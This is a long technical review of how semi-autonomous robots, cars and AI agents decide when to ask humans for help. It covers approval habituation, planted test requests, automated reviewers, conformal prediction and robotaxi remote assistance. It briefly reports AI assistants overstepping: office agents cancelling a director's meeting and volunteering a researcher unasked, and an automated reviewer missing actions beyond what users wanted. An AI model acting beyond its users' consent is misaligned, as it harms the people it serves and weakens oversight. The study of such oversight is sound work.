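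The meaning of approvals also changes as users gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. In CAS terms, experienced users had moved from verified to supervised autonomy. A model that counted only their approvals would indicate growing trust but leave out the extra interruptions.

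*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run evidence. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

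Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This evidence isn't decisive, since better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents received updates that year, which may have improved their code, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. A CAS likewise can't use approvals alone to distinguish a supervisor who has learned that the car is good from one who has stopped checking.

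### Checking approvals, and what the checks cost

The most direct remedy is to record what happened after each approval, separately from the approval itself. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval rates next to the defects that later turned up in the code. For a car, the equivalent might be a list of approved passes that forced another driver to brake. Such a record takes time to build because serious failures are rare and somebody has to judge the near misses. It also covers only actions that went ahead.

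Planting clearly unsafe requests is a faster way to test how careful an approver is. Out of ten such requests, the careful approver would refuse eight on average and the careless one would refuse one. A rule that classifies anyone who refuses five or more as careful would misclassify either of them less than 1% of the time. The car must never carry out a planted request, even if the person approves it, and must exclude the answers from its feedback profile. This works at l1, where the person answers before the car acts. Testing supervision at l2 would mean starting a dangerous manoeuvre, so it should be done in a simulator. Planted requests also take up people's time, and supervisors who discover them may resent them or mistake real warnings for tests.

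A designer can also measure how people answer without testing them. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a request, and how often they open the supporting evidence. This takes little effort, but the results are hard to interpret because an expert may also decide quickly and rarely reject anything.

Adding a second reviewer helps if the second one is careful and notices different things. If two independent careful reviewers both accept an action, the chance that it is safe rises from 80% to 99%. With two careless ones, it rises only to 83%. Either way, the work roughly doubles, and the share of safe actions that at least one reviewer refuses rises from 2% to 4%. Rotating supervisors, which Yu and colleagues recommend for code review, has a further drawback in a CAS because the car's feedback model describes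 one person and would have to learn each new supervisor's habits.

The second reviewer can be a machine. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. It missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In ordinary use, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

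Another option is to let the person answer "not sure". Suppose the careless approver then accepts 90% of safe actions and 45% of unsafe ones. One approval would raise the chance that the action is safe from 80% to 89%, nearly as much as ten approvals did before. But whenever the person answered "not sure", the car would have to wait, choose another action or find someone else to ask, and this would happen for some safe actions too. People might also use the answer to avoid deciding, as Yan's participants did with "ask". Salerno and colleagues recommend a different addition, letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. A supervisor could then refuse to let the car edge out now without objecting to the pass.

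Finally, the robot can measure its own performance. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot first simulates its task many times to calculate its confidence of reaching an acceptable result, such as finishing within 60 seconds. While it works, it compares its observations with its predictions using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. A value near 0 means the observation was very unexpected. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot repeats the simulations and reports its new confidence to the supervisor. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real robot.

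This gives the supervisor evidence that doesn't depend on their own impressions, and it can show whether the robot is doing better or worse than expected. But the simulations take computing power, and they are only as good as the robot's model of the world, so a robot that can't detect ice will overestimate its chance of success on an icy path until its wheels slip.

A designer could therefore let a refusal reduce autonomy immediately, and require both the person's agreement and a good record of outcomes before increasing it. *Making Agents More Consistent* includes part of this rule, requiring a person to authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy but not a reduction. For a CAS, the full rule would slow progress towards unsupervised operation, and somebody would have to decide how good the record must be, which brings back the kind of cut-off that Basich and colleagues wanted to avoid.

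## Acting in situations the robot has not met

A robot's past success is evidence only about the kinds of situations it has already met. A car that has passed 300 parked trucks in one town will eventually meet something new, and how a competence-aware system responds depends on how the new situation differs from earlier ones.

### Unvisited, mistaken and missing states

The mildest case is a state that the model contains but the car has never entered, such as a truck with an oncoming vehicle at a new distance. The car has a model of what its actions do there, and its autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy it may use. It lacks only feedback, so it uses the uniform starting guess or an estimate from similar states. The convergence theorems apply if the car keeps returning to the state, but they don't guarantee that its first decision there will be good.

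A state that looks familiar but differs in a way the robot doesn't represent is harder to notice. Suppose one parked truck in 200 has a crew stepping in and out of the road, and the car's state doesn't include people on foot. A car that makes 50 supervised passes has a 78% chance of never meeting a crew. With an estimated override rate of 2%, it requests permission to pass unsupervised, and the supervisor agrees. When it later meets a crew, it passes at l3, because its profile has one entry for both kinds of truck. Basich and colleagues point out that a system with missing features still converges to its competence for the features it does use. But here that estimate is an average that mostly reflects trucks without crews. Adding the missing feature would help, but the system needs feedback from trucks with crews to find it.

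Other situations don't correspond to any state in the model. For example, none of the overtaking simulation's 50 states describes a flooded road. The transition probabilities, the feedback profile and the autonomy profile all take a state as input, so the framework defines no permitted or best level of autonomy here. If the perception software reports the nearest match, the car drives as though the road were dry. If it reports nothing, the planner has no policy to follow. Basich and colleagues leave detecting and recovering from failures to other research. They mention a 2019 method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which uses human demonstrations to learn where an agent trained in simulation has blind spots, so that the agent can hand over control there.

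### How far one answer should reach

To estimate feedback for an unvisited state, a CAS has to generalise from visited ones, and the designer decides how broadly. Basich and colleagues considered broad generalisation especially important on the simulated campus, because a robot with random errands might rarely see any particular door again. If the robot needed 20 answers for each of 30 doors, the supervisor would have to give 600, whereas a robot that treated all the doors alike might need only 20 in total.

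Pooling counts across doors is risky because the doors may differ. Suppose the supervisor has approved 20 requests at green doors in one building but refuses every green door in the next, where the colour means something else. If the robot pools its counts from both buildings, its predicted chance of approval in the second building starts at 95% and doesn't fall below 50% until the 21st refusal. With a separate count for each building, it would start at 50% and fall to 33% after one refusal.

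Under the group's narrower rule for overtaking, an approval applies only at the distance from oncoming traffic where it was given, so the supervisor has to answer similar questions several times. This is manageable because the manoeuvre has few states and the car passes through many of them on each trip. Even under this rule, the car applies what it learned on one single-lane road to another, which would be a mistake if the next road had a hidden driveway.

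A designer could also generalise in one direction only. If the supervisor lets the car edge out when an oncoming vehicle is near, they would probably allow it when the vehicle is farther away, but not the reverse. This works for distance but not for door colour. Generalising predictions more broadly than permissions also seems sensible, because an overly broad prediction may lead to a request that the person refuses, whereas an overly broad permission for l3 may lead to an action that nobody checks.

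### Defaults for new situations

With the uniform starting guess, the car would attempt a turn at an intersection it has never seen. Under the intersection costs from the navigation study, a 50% chance of acceptance gives supervised autonomy the lowest cost of the three levels the car may use at first. Only the autonomy profile can prevent the attempt, which is a good reason to allow only l0 and l1 in unfamiliar places at first.

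The designer could make the guess more pessimistic. If the car started with ten imaginary overrides and one imaginary clean run, it would estimate a 9% chance of acceptance and hand over control. But then it would get no feedback on its own turns, and the higher expected cost might make it avoid new intersections altogether, so it would gain no experience of them.

A robot in a situation its model doesn't cover needs a fallback that doesn't depend on identifying the state, such as stopping and calling a person. This suits a delivery robot in a corridor but not a car halfway past a truck, and an unexpected event that affects a whole city could stop many robotaxis at once. The robot must also detect that its model doesn't fit before it can use the fallback.

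### How the Electric Elves misjudged new cases

The Electric Elves office assistants learned their decision trees from about a dozen attributes of each decision. The assistants over-generalised and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues partly blame over-generalisation for another failure, when an assistant volunteered Tambe, one of the researchers, for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had learned from only a few examples, and it acted when the time limit for his answer ran out.

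A decision tree puts every new case into some branch, even if that branch was learned from only three examples. The assistants' trees also didn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle all the special cases, but only with a great deal of training data.

The repair made these costs explicit. The value of a decision made at time t became

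EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t)

where EQ is the expected quality of the decision, including the cost of getting it wrong, and W is the cost of having kept everybody waiting. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its user can't attend a meeting. Cancelling correctly is worth 5. If cancelling an informal chat by mistake costs 10, the expected value of cancelling is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so the assistant might as well cancel. If the meeting is with the director and a mistake costs 100, the expected value is −5.5, and the assistant should ask first.

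The assistant also planned what to do if no answer came. In the group's model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone had a value of 14.8, waiting indefinitely for the user had a value of −277, and asking first but deciding alone if the user did not answer had a value of 41.9. For a large meeting at which the user was a passive participant and away from the department, asking first had no higher value than deciding alone. Users took an average of an hour to answer on a handheld device, compared with five minutes at a workstation. The group also effectively banned a fourth postponement of the same meeting, so that a meeting could not be delayed almost 50 times, as had happened before.

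Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the repair, the assistants never repeated the earlier failures, and their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too soon. But some users started arriving early in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

The repair made wrong guesses less likely to cause harm, but it didn't make the guesses more accurate. It still needed people to set sensible costs and the assistant's probabilities to be roughly right. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time when it is "90% sure", even the informal chat isn't worth cancelling.

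### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a rule with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. In their method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gives its confidence in each. The robot decides whether to ask for help as follows:

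1. Collect calibration cases, which are situations where a person has marked the correct option.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
3. Sort the N scores and take number (N + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the target error rate.
4. In a new situation, score every option in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.
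5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

With 100 cases and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, because 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 30% confidence. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives 50% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If the model gives them 85% and 10%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

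The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new situation's correct option among the scores from the 100 calibration cases. If the new situation comes from the same source as those cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. The robot keeps the correct option if that score is among the lowest 91, which has a 91/101 chance, or just over 90%. This holds even for a poor model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model. When the group ran the same test without the robot, using OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5, the rate was 86%.

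The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. A single set of 100 cases could easily give a true rate from about 84% to 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold until they could be 99% sure of reaching their target. Labelling them took 1.5 to 4 hours.

A robot arm sorting toy food with a target of 75% completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the arm completes it. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, and careless approvers often don't.

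Much of the later work tries to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself so that fewer options pass the threshold. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model first list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, which makes its confidence more accurate before the threshold is applied. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead changes what the threshold controls and tests each threshold on complete attempts at a task, because an uncertain early step can cause a failure much later.

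A CAS could apply the same method to its predictions of human feedback. If both "override" and "no feedback" passed the threshold when the system was considering a turn, it would ask for approval before turning.

### When the calibration cases are no guide

The ranking argument fails if new situations differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the robot moves to a second kitchen, where the model gives the correct option less than 30% confidence in 40% of situations. With the old 30% threshold, the robot drops the correct option 40% of the time instead of 10%. If only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking.

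*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper about optimisation software, proves that the guaranteed rate falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ if the new situations differ from the calibration cases by at most ρ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the old and new settings. If 15% of situations in the new kitchen are of a kind that never occurred in the old one and the rest are unchanged, ρ is 0.15 and a 90% guarantee becomes 75%. In a completely unfamiliar setting, ρ is 1 and no guarantee remains.

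A designer who expects a small shift can set a stricter threshold. To keep the 90% guarantee with a ρ of 0.05, the robot would use the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st. If ρ is 0.1, the robot must keep every option, so it asks every time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes robust versions of the method, which also cover only shifts up to a limit that someone must set in advance. For a robot in a new place, that limit is a guess. The experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theory. *CoFineLLM* reports that its method still worked on real robots in tasks and environments that differed from the calibration cases.

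The robot can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the guarantee may fail when a system updates its safety margins, because its new behaviour changes the situations it faces. A CAS changes its behaviour whenever it gains a level of autonomy. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds the method's central assumption less plausible for tasks with many steps. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but the calibration sequences must still come from the same source as the new ones.

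Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem of missing features either. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. If the camera misses the plastic bowl, the model may produce only one option, and the robot then puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

### Judging a place by what the camera sees

A robot that records its failures by location has to fail in a new building before it can learn where it is likely to fail there. The camera-based method by Rabiee and colleagues avoids many of these failures because it can recognise misleading surfaces, such as plain or reflective ones, in places the robot has never been. The robot starts by assuming a small chance of failure on every stretch of the map. It then adjusts each estimate as camera images come in, and can plan another route before it fails.

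Rabiee and colleagues' method correctly predicted more than 70% of navigation failures in a simulated environment that the robot had never seen, including both failures that ended the task and those that a person could fix. A simpler network that predicted failures directly from the whole camera image did about as well as the method in familiar surroundings but much worse in new ones. The method made most of its mistakes where the cause of the failure looked very different from the training examples. A robot using it can therefore recognise a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar building, but it still depends on the designer's defaults for new kinds of hazard.

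## Asking the right helper at the right time

So far the planner has dealt with a single human authority whose behavior eventually becomes consistent. A hospital or delivery company has several people who might help its robots, and each is more alert at the start of a shift than at the end. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the framework to this setting. Its contextual competence-aware system (CoCAS) works with several operators who differ from one another and whose condition changes at random, and the system's competence depends on this context.

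The definition of competence needs little change. It already depended on one person's true feedback probabilities, and a CoCAS in effect requires a set of these probabilities for each operator in each condition.

An ordinary CAS would pool feedback from all its operators. Suppose two supervisors work equal shifts, and one approves 98% of requests to push through a half-open door while the other approves 40%. The robot's estimate of the approval rate would settle at 69%, which is too low for the first supervisor and too high for the second.

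According to *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, all the guarantees of a CAS extend to a CoCAS. It stays level-safe if it starts that way, its feedback estimates converge, and it becomes level-optimal in the limit. According to the dissertation, a CoCAS can also describe everything a CAS can, plus some situations that a CAS can't. The extra context arguably makes the guarantees more believable, because they assume that feedback comes from a fixed distribution. A supervisor who overrides less often when tired violates this assumption, but might satisfy it if the tired and rested states are treated separately.

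Modeling each operator's condition separately takes more data. Four operators who can each be fresh or tired make eight cases. Ruling out a 1% override rate takes 299 runs without an override for one case, so it would take 2,392 for all eight if the system shared nothing between them. A designer also has to decide whether the day supervisor's permission for unsupervised driving still holds when the night supervisor arrives.

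### Two helpers for one blocked doorway

Suppose a delivery robot stops at a doorway that a trolley is partly blocking. A fresh expert would free it 95% of the time but is busy for two minutes. A tired novice is free now and would succeed 60% of the time. Either person needs one minute, each minute of delay costs 1, and a failed rescue costs a further F. The expected costs, with these invented figures, are:

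- **Wait for the expert:** 3 + 0.05F
- **Ask the novice now:** 1 + 0.4F

| If the rescue fails | F | Wait for the expert | Ask the novice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by moves the trolley | 3 | 3.15 | 2.2 |
| A technician has to walk over | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| The robot tips over and breaks | 200 | 13 | 81 |

Waiting for the expert is better once F exceeds 2/0.35, or about 5.7. But if the expert will be busy for ten minutes, the threshold rises to about 29, and the robot should ask the novice even if a failure means calling a technician. The robot therefore needs to predict when each person will be free as well as estimate their skill.

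If a failed attempt does no harm and leaves the robot where it was, the robot can do better by asking both helpers in turn. The novice tries first, and the expert takes over at the two-minute mark if necessary. With at most one attempt each, this takes 1.8 minutes on average, compared with three minutes for the expert alone, and the chance that both fail is only 2% if their failures are independent.

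If the novice would succeed 80% of the time when fresh, waiting for the expert would be worthwhile only if F exceeded about 13.3. The robot therefore needs to know whether the novice is tired only if F is between 5.7 and 13.3, because outside that range the right choice is the same either way.

### Inferring fatigue from results

A robot can look up who is on duty, but usually not how tired they are. Costen, Rigter and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), treat the operator's condition as hidden. They criticise the 2020 CAS paper for assuming the human driver is perfect. The CAS model could in principle use τ to represent a person who fails, but the simulated people in its tests always completed the manoeuvre.

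The model is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the system observes some parts of the state and has to infer others. This system observes the environment and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible condition of each operator. At every step it chooses who takes control, observes the result and updates the belief, without needing a camera pointed at the operator.

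In one test, a simulated drone has to take a good photo at each of four waypoints. An alert person succeeds 90% of the time, a tired person 30% and the autopilot 60%. For the next photo alone, the person is the better choice if they are more than 50% likely to be alert. Suppose the system's belief is 80%. A bad photo lowers it to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

so the autopilot now looks better. A good photo would have raised it to 92%. The weakness is that an alert operator also takes a bad photo one time in ten, and once the system stops giving that person control, it gets no further evidence about them. In the drone example, a tired person also never recovers, so the system gains nothing by letting them rest.

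The chance of becoming tired during each task is 1 − (½)^(1/n). Costen and colleagues describe n as the average number of tasks before fatigue, but in this formula it is the number of tasks after which the person is 50% likely to be tired. If n is 7, the average is about 10.6, so a designer who entered a measured average as n would make the simulated operator tire too late.

Costen and colleagues compared this approach with a model in which the person always tires after a fixed number of tasks, and with one that estimates the person's condition without using their results. When all three had the correct fatigue rate, this approach used the least fuel, but the averages all lay between roughly 520 and 545, so it saved at most about 5%. The advantage was larger when the models were wrong. When the fixed model assumed the person would tire after seven tasks and they actually tired sooner, it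 kept giving them control while they were failing, whereas this approach stopped after the failures.

In a second test, two programs of different skill stood in for the human player of Angry Birds, a game in which players catapult birds at pigs. The system didn't know which program was playing. It did better by inferring the program's skill during the game than by using an average when the better program played 25%, 50% or 75% of games. When the skill was certain in advance, inferring it made little difference. The system did not do significantly worse when it assumed an even mix of the two programs, whatever the true mix was. This is encouraging for designers who know only roughly how skilled their operators are, although neither test included a real person.

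Value iteration solves the simpler models exactly. For the hidden-state model, the group used an approximate search, with three million simulated trials for the drone and 300,000 for the game. The drone problem has one person with two possible conditions, and four such people would have 16 combinations.

A designer who can measure attention directly may be able to avoid this extra computation. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, include the person's engagement and responsiveness in the planning state without modelling beliefs about them, so value iteration still works. As engagement falls, the robot may delay, seek confirmation or act alone, and it can account for how that choice will affect the person's later engagement. The framework covers one person and one robot, with larger teams left to future work.

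### Several robots bidding for one person

When several robots share one operator, helping one robot makes the others wait. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, studied this problem for an operator of unknown skill. They left two cases to future work: teams with several operators, and operators whose performance changes during a mission.

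Planning for all the robots together quickly becomes impractical. In a test where each robot had ten tasks, the joint planner took 10.5 minutes per decision with two robots and about 193 minutes with three. The group therefore had each robot plan separately and submit a bid:

bid = expected value with the person's help − expected value without it

The person helps the robot that makes the highest positive bid, and the others carry on alone. All the robots then update a shared belief about the person's skill.

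A robot that bids for a person's help only for its own benefit will undervalue what the other robots could learn about that person's skill. Suppose the person's skill θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They succeed at one robot's low-value tasks with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ, and at another robot's valuable tasks with probability 0.05 + 0.8θ. The predicted chance of success at a valuable task is initially 45%. One success at a low-value task raises it to 56%, and one failure lowers it to 32%. It may therefore be worth having the person try a low-value task first, even if the robot could have done it alone.

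To encourage this, the group added a bonus for reducing uncertainty about θ:

(1 − α) · ordinary reward + α · expected fall in variance

With α between 0.4 and 0.6, the bidding system did about as well as the joint planner in the two-robot test, using two minutes per decision. The system explored too little at lower values and too much at higher ones. The right weight depends on the units of the reward, and the group set it to 0.99 in a later navigation test.

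In that test, four simulated robots followed fixed paths through city blocks. Their average reward was −132 with bidding, compared with −200 for an earlier method that assumes the person's performance is already known. Bidding also did better with every team size from two to eight when the robots moved on a grid. The average reward per robot fell as the team grew because the person had less time for each robot.

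### Learning when an alert is worth sending

Bidding determines which robot gets help, but not when a lone robot should interrupt someone. Jiang and colleagues used records of past interventions to train a robot to make this decision. The robot explores tunnels and similar places, and a remote person can help it past an obstacle by placing a waypoint on its map.

The training data came from 134 simulated exploration episodes, which the group divided into more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps, some of them overlapping. To vary the help, they modeled how people place waypoints, using an earlier study of 27 participants. They fitted separate models for novices and experts, and assigned participants of intermediate experience to one category or the other based on their performance.

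The method is offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience without trying out its own choices during training. At each step, the robot either continues or sends an alert. A neural network receives the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since the last alert and a local map of obstacles. The network learns to estimate the value of each choice, and also to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how helpful an intervention would be.

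The robot earns +1 when its explored area grows and −1 when it doesn't. If somebody responds to an alert and the area grows by x, it earns

1 + 10 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and if their help achieves nothing, it loses 1. An unanswered alert earns +1 if the robot stays stuck and −1 if it gets going by itself.

This formula gives about 6 for the smallest improvement and almost 11, its maximum, for an increase of 5, so it barely distinguishes a decent rescue from an excellent one. It also credits the person with progress the robot might have made anyway. To check this, the group replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), so the interventions did help on average.

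The comparison between simulated novice and expert operators used 100 simulated runs, 50 with each type. The simplest competing method sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The strongest, LinUCB, also learned from the data but based each choice only on its immediate reward.

| Simulated operator and alert method | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per alert (m²) | Progress within 10 s of an alert (m²) |
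|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, fixed rule | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Novice, LinUCB | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Novice, new method | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Expert, fixed rule | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Expert, LinUCB | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| Expert, new method | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 | 15.0 |

Compared with the fixed rule, the new method increased the explored area by 14% for novices and 17% for experts. The difference was clearest in interruptions. Dividing the explored area by the area per alert suggests that alerts fell from about 40 to 13 per run for novices and from 24 to 11 for experts. Compared with LinUCB, the new method increased the explored area by only 5% for novices and 3% for experts. Much of the improvement over the fixed rule therefore comes from using context at all.

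The group then tested the method with 20 people supervising a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned alerts. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly, so they couldn't watch it constantly.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
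|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts significantly increased the explored area and reduced workload compared with both alternatives. Multiplying the averages suggests that unproductive alerts fell from about nine to four per session, while productive ones fell only from eight to seven. The differences in recovery time, trust and how useful people found the alerts weren't statistically significant.

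Most of the participants were novices, so this test can't confirm the simulated results for experts. It also didn't include LinUCB. The simulated operators always responded immediately, so the robot had little chance to learn when a person is too busy to answer. In the doorway example, the robot might correctly conclude that it needs help but would have no way to choose between the expert and the novice.

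### When the robot is unsure what the person saw

The exploring robot also has to act without knowing its exact state. It uses a network to summarise its recent history instead of calculating a probability for each possible state. A CAS can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to record every feedback signal under a particular state.

Suppose the car behind the parked truck thinks there is a 70% chance that the oncoming lane is clear, and the person overrides it as it edges out. If the car records the override under the most likely state, it will learn that the person objects to edging out when the road is clear. It would do better to treat the override as evidence about the road. If this person overrides 90% of the time when a vehicle is coming and 5% when the lane is clear, the chance that something was coming rises from 30% to

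0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%

The car could then record 0.89 of an override under "vehicle coming" and 0.11 under "clear". But this calculation uses the feedback probabilities that the car is trying to learn. With the uniform starting guess, the override doesn't change the car's estimate of whether a vehicle is coming, so the car records 70% of the override under the wrong state. The car could often find out which state was correct by waiting until it can see the lane, unless the person has already pulled back behind the truck.

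Basich and colleagues list this in the journal article as one of two main barriers to using a CAS under partial observability. The other is defining competence when the car has only a belief. Taking the competence of the most likely state can be dangerous, as an example based on the earlier intersection costs shows. Here a late override costs 100 and an unsupervised crash costs 1,000:

| Level | Lane clear | Vehicle coming | 70% chance of clear |
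|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 | 15 | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 1 | 101 | 31 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |

Unsupervised autonomy is best when the lane is clear, human control is best when it isn't, and verified autonomy, in which the car asks for approval, is best when the car can't tell. Verified autonomy was never the correct final level in the group's fully observable simulations. When the car is uncertain about the road, however, it stays useful in the long run, provided that the person can see more than the car can.

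The journal article suggests defining competence for observations instead of states. The car would then learn which level to use when its view is blocked, whatever is behind the truck. This works well if the supervisor can't see the lane either and brakes for that reason. It works less well if the supervisor can see past the truck, because the car would average together overrides that had different causes.

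The dissertation goes further than the article and states that the CAS model extends to partially observable settings "in a well-defined manner". A sound definition specifies what the car must calculate, but the calculation may still require a lot of computation. The drone's planner needed three million trials when the only hidden fact was whether one person was tired, and a car in traffic would also have to consider hidden vehicles.

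## Running remote assistance for driverless fleets

Asking a person for help is most useful when the person can interpret a road situation that the car can't. Driverless taxi companies already rely on this kind of help. For example, a Waymo car that is unsure whether a school bus is loading children can ask a helper in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. Each helper serves many cars. Because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, the car has to stay safe while it waits for an answer.

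### Assistance, driving and monitoring

People can help a driverless car from a distance in three ways:

- **Remote assistance:** the helper answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path, and the car does the driving.
- **Remote driving:** the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.
- **Monitoring:** the person watches one or more cars and steps in on seeing a problem, without waiting for a request.

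The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same distinction between an assistant and a driver. In CAS terms, remote assistance is closest to verified autonomy (l1), remote driving to no autonomy (l0), and monitoring to supervised autonomy (l2).

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its helpers neither drive its cars nor watch them continuously. A specially trained helper can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's helpers can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving.

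Koopman disputes the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that one input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a car might count as SAE Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it is asking for help. The comparison seems strained, because a Level 2 driver supervises the road throughout, while a Waymo helper sees one question and moves on. But he is right that the helper's answer can determine what the car does next.

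### From the car's question to the helper's answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. A typical request goes like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as cones across a pick-up area. It slows or stops, and sends a question or a proposed plan.
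2. Software assigns the request to a free helper. At Waymo, the helper must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The helper looks at the car's cameras and other sensor data.
4. The helper answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or refuses.
6. The helper returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

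Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Each exchange takes seconds on average, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey. The cars also request help even when they could confidently proceed alone, and they resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

The car and its remote helper can each refuse the other's proposal. At May Mobility, a car needs a helper's approval to act outside its pre-approved behaviour, much as a competence-aware system (CAS) does at level l1. The car can then reject, adjust or delay whatever the helper suggests. The standard CAS has no such second check. Waymo gives an example in which a helper suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

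If no remote operator answers or the connection fails, the vehicle has to manage alone. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway, and Motional's cars to come to a controlled stop. A stopped car is usually safe for the people inside it, but it may block others. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reported that a police officer had to get into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting in Austin and drive it out of the way.

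### Who the helpers are

The table combines the companies' replies with follow-up answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the helper, excluding the helper's thinking time.

| Company | Where helpers work | Driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
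| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 at worst | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
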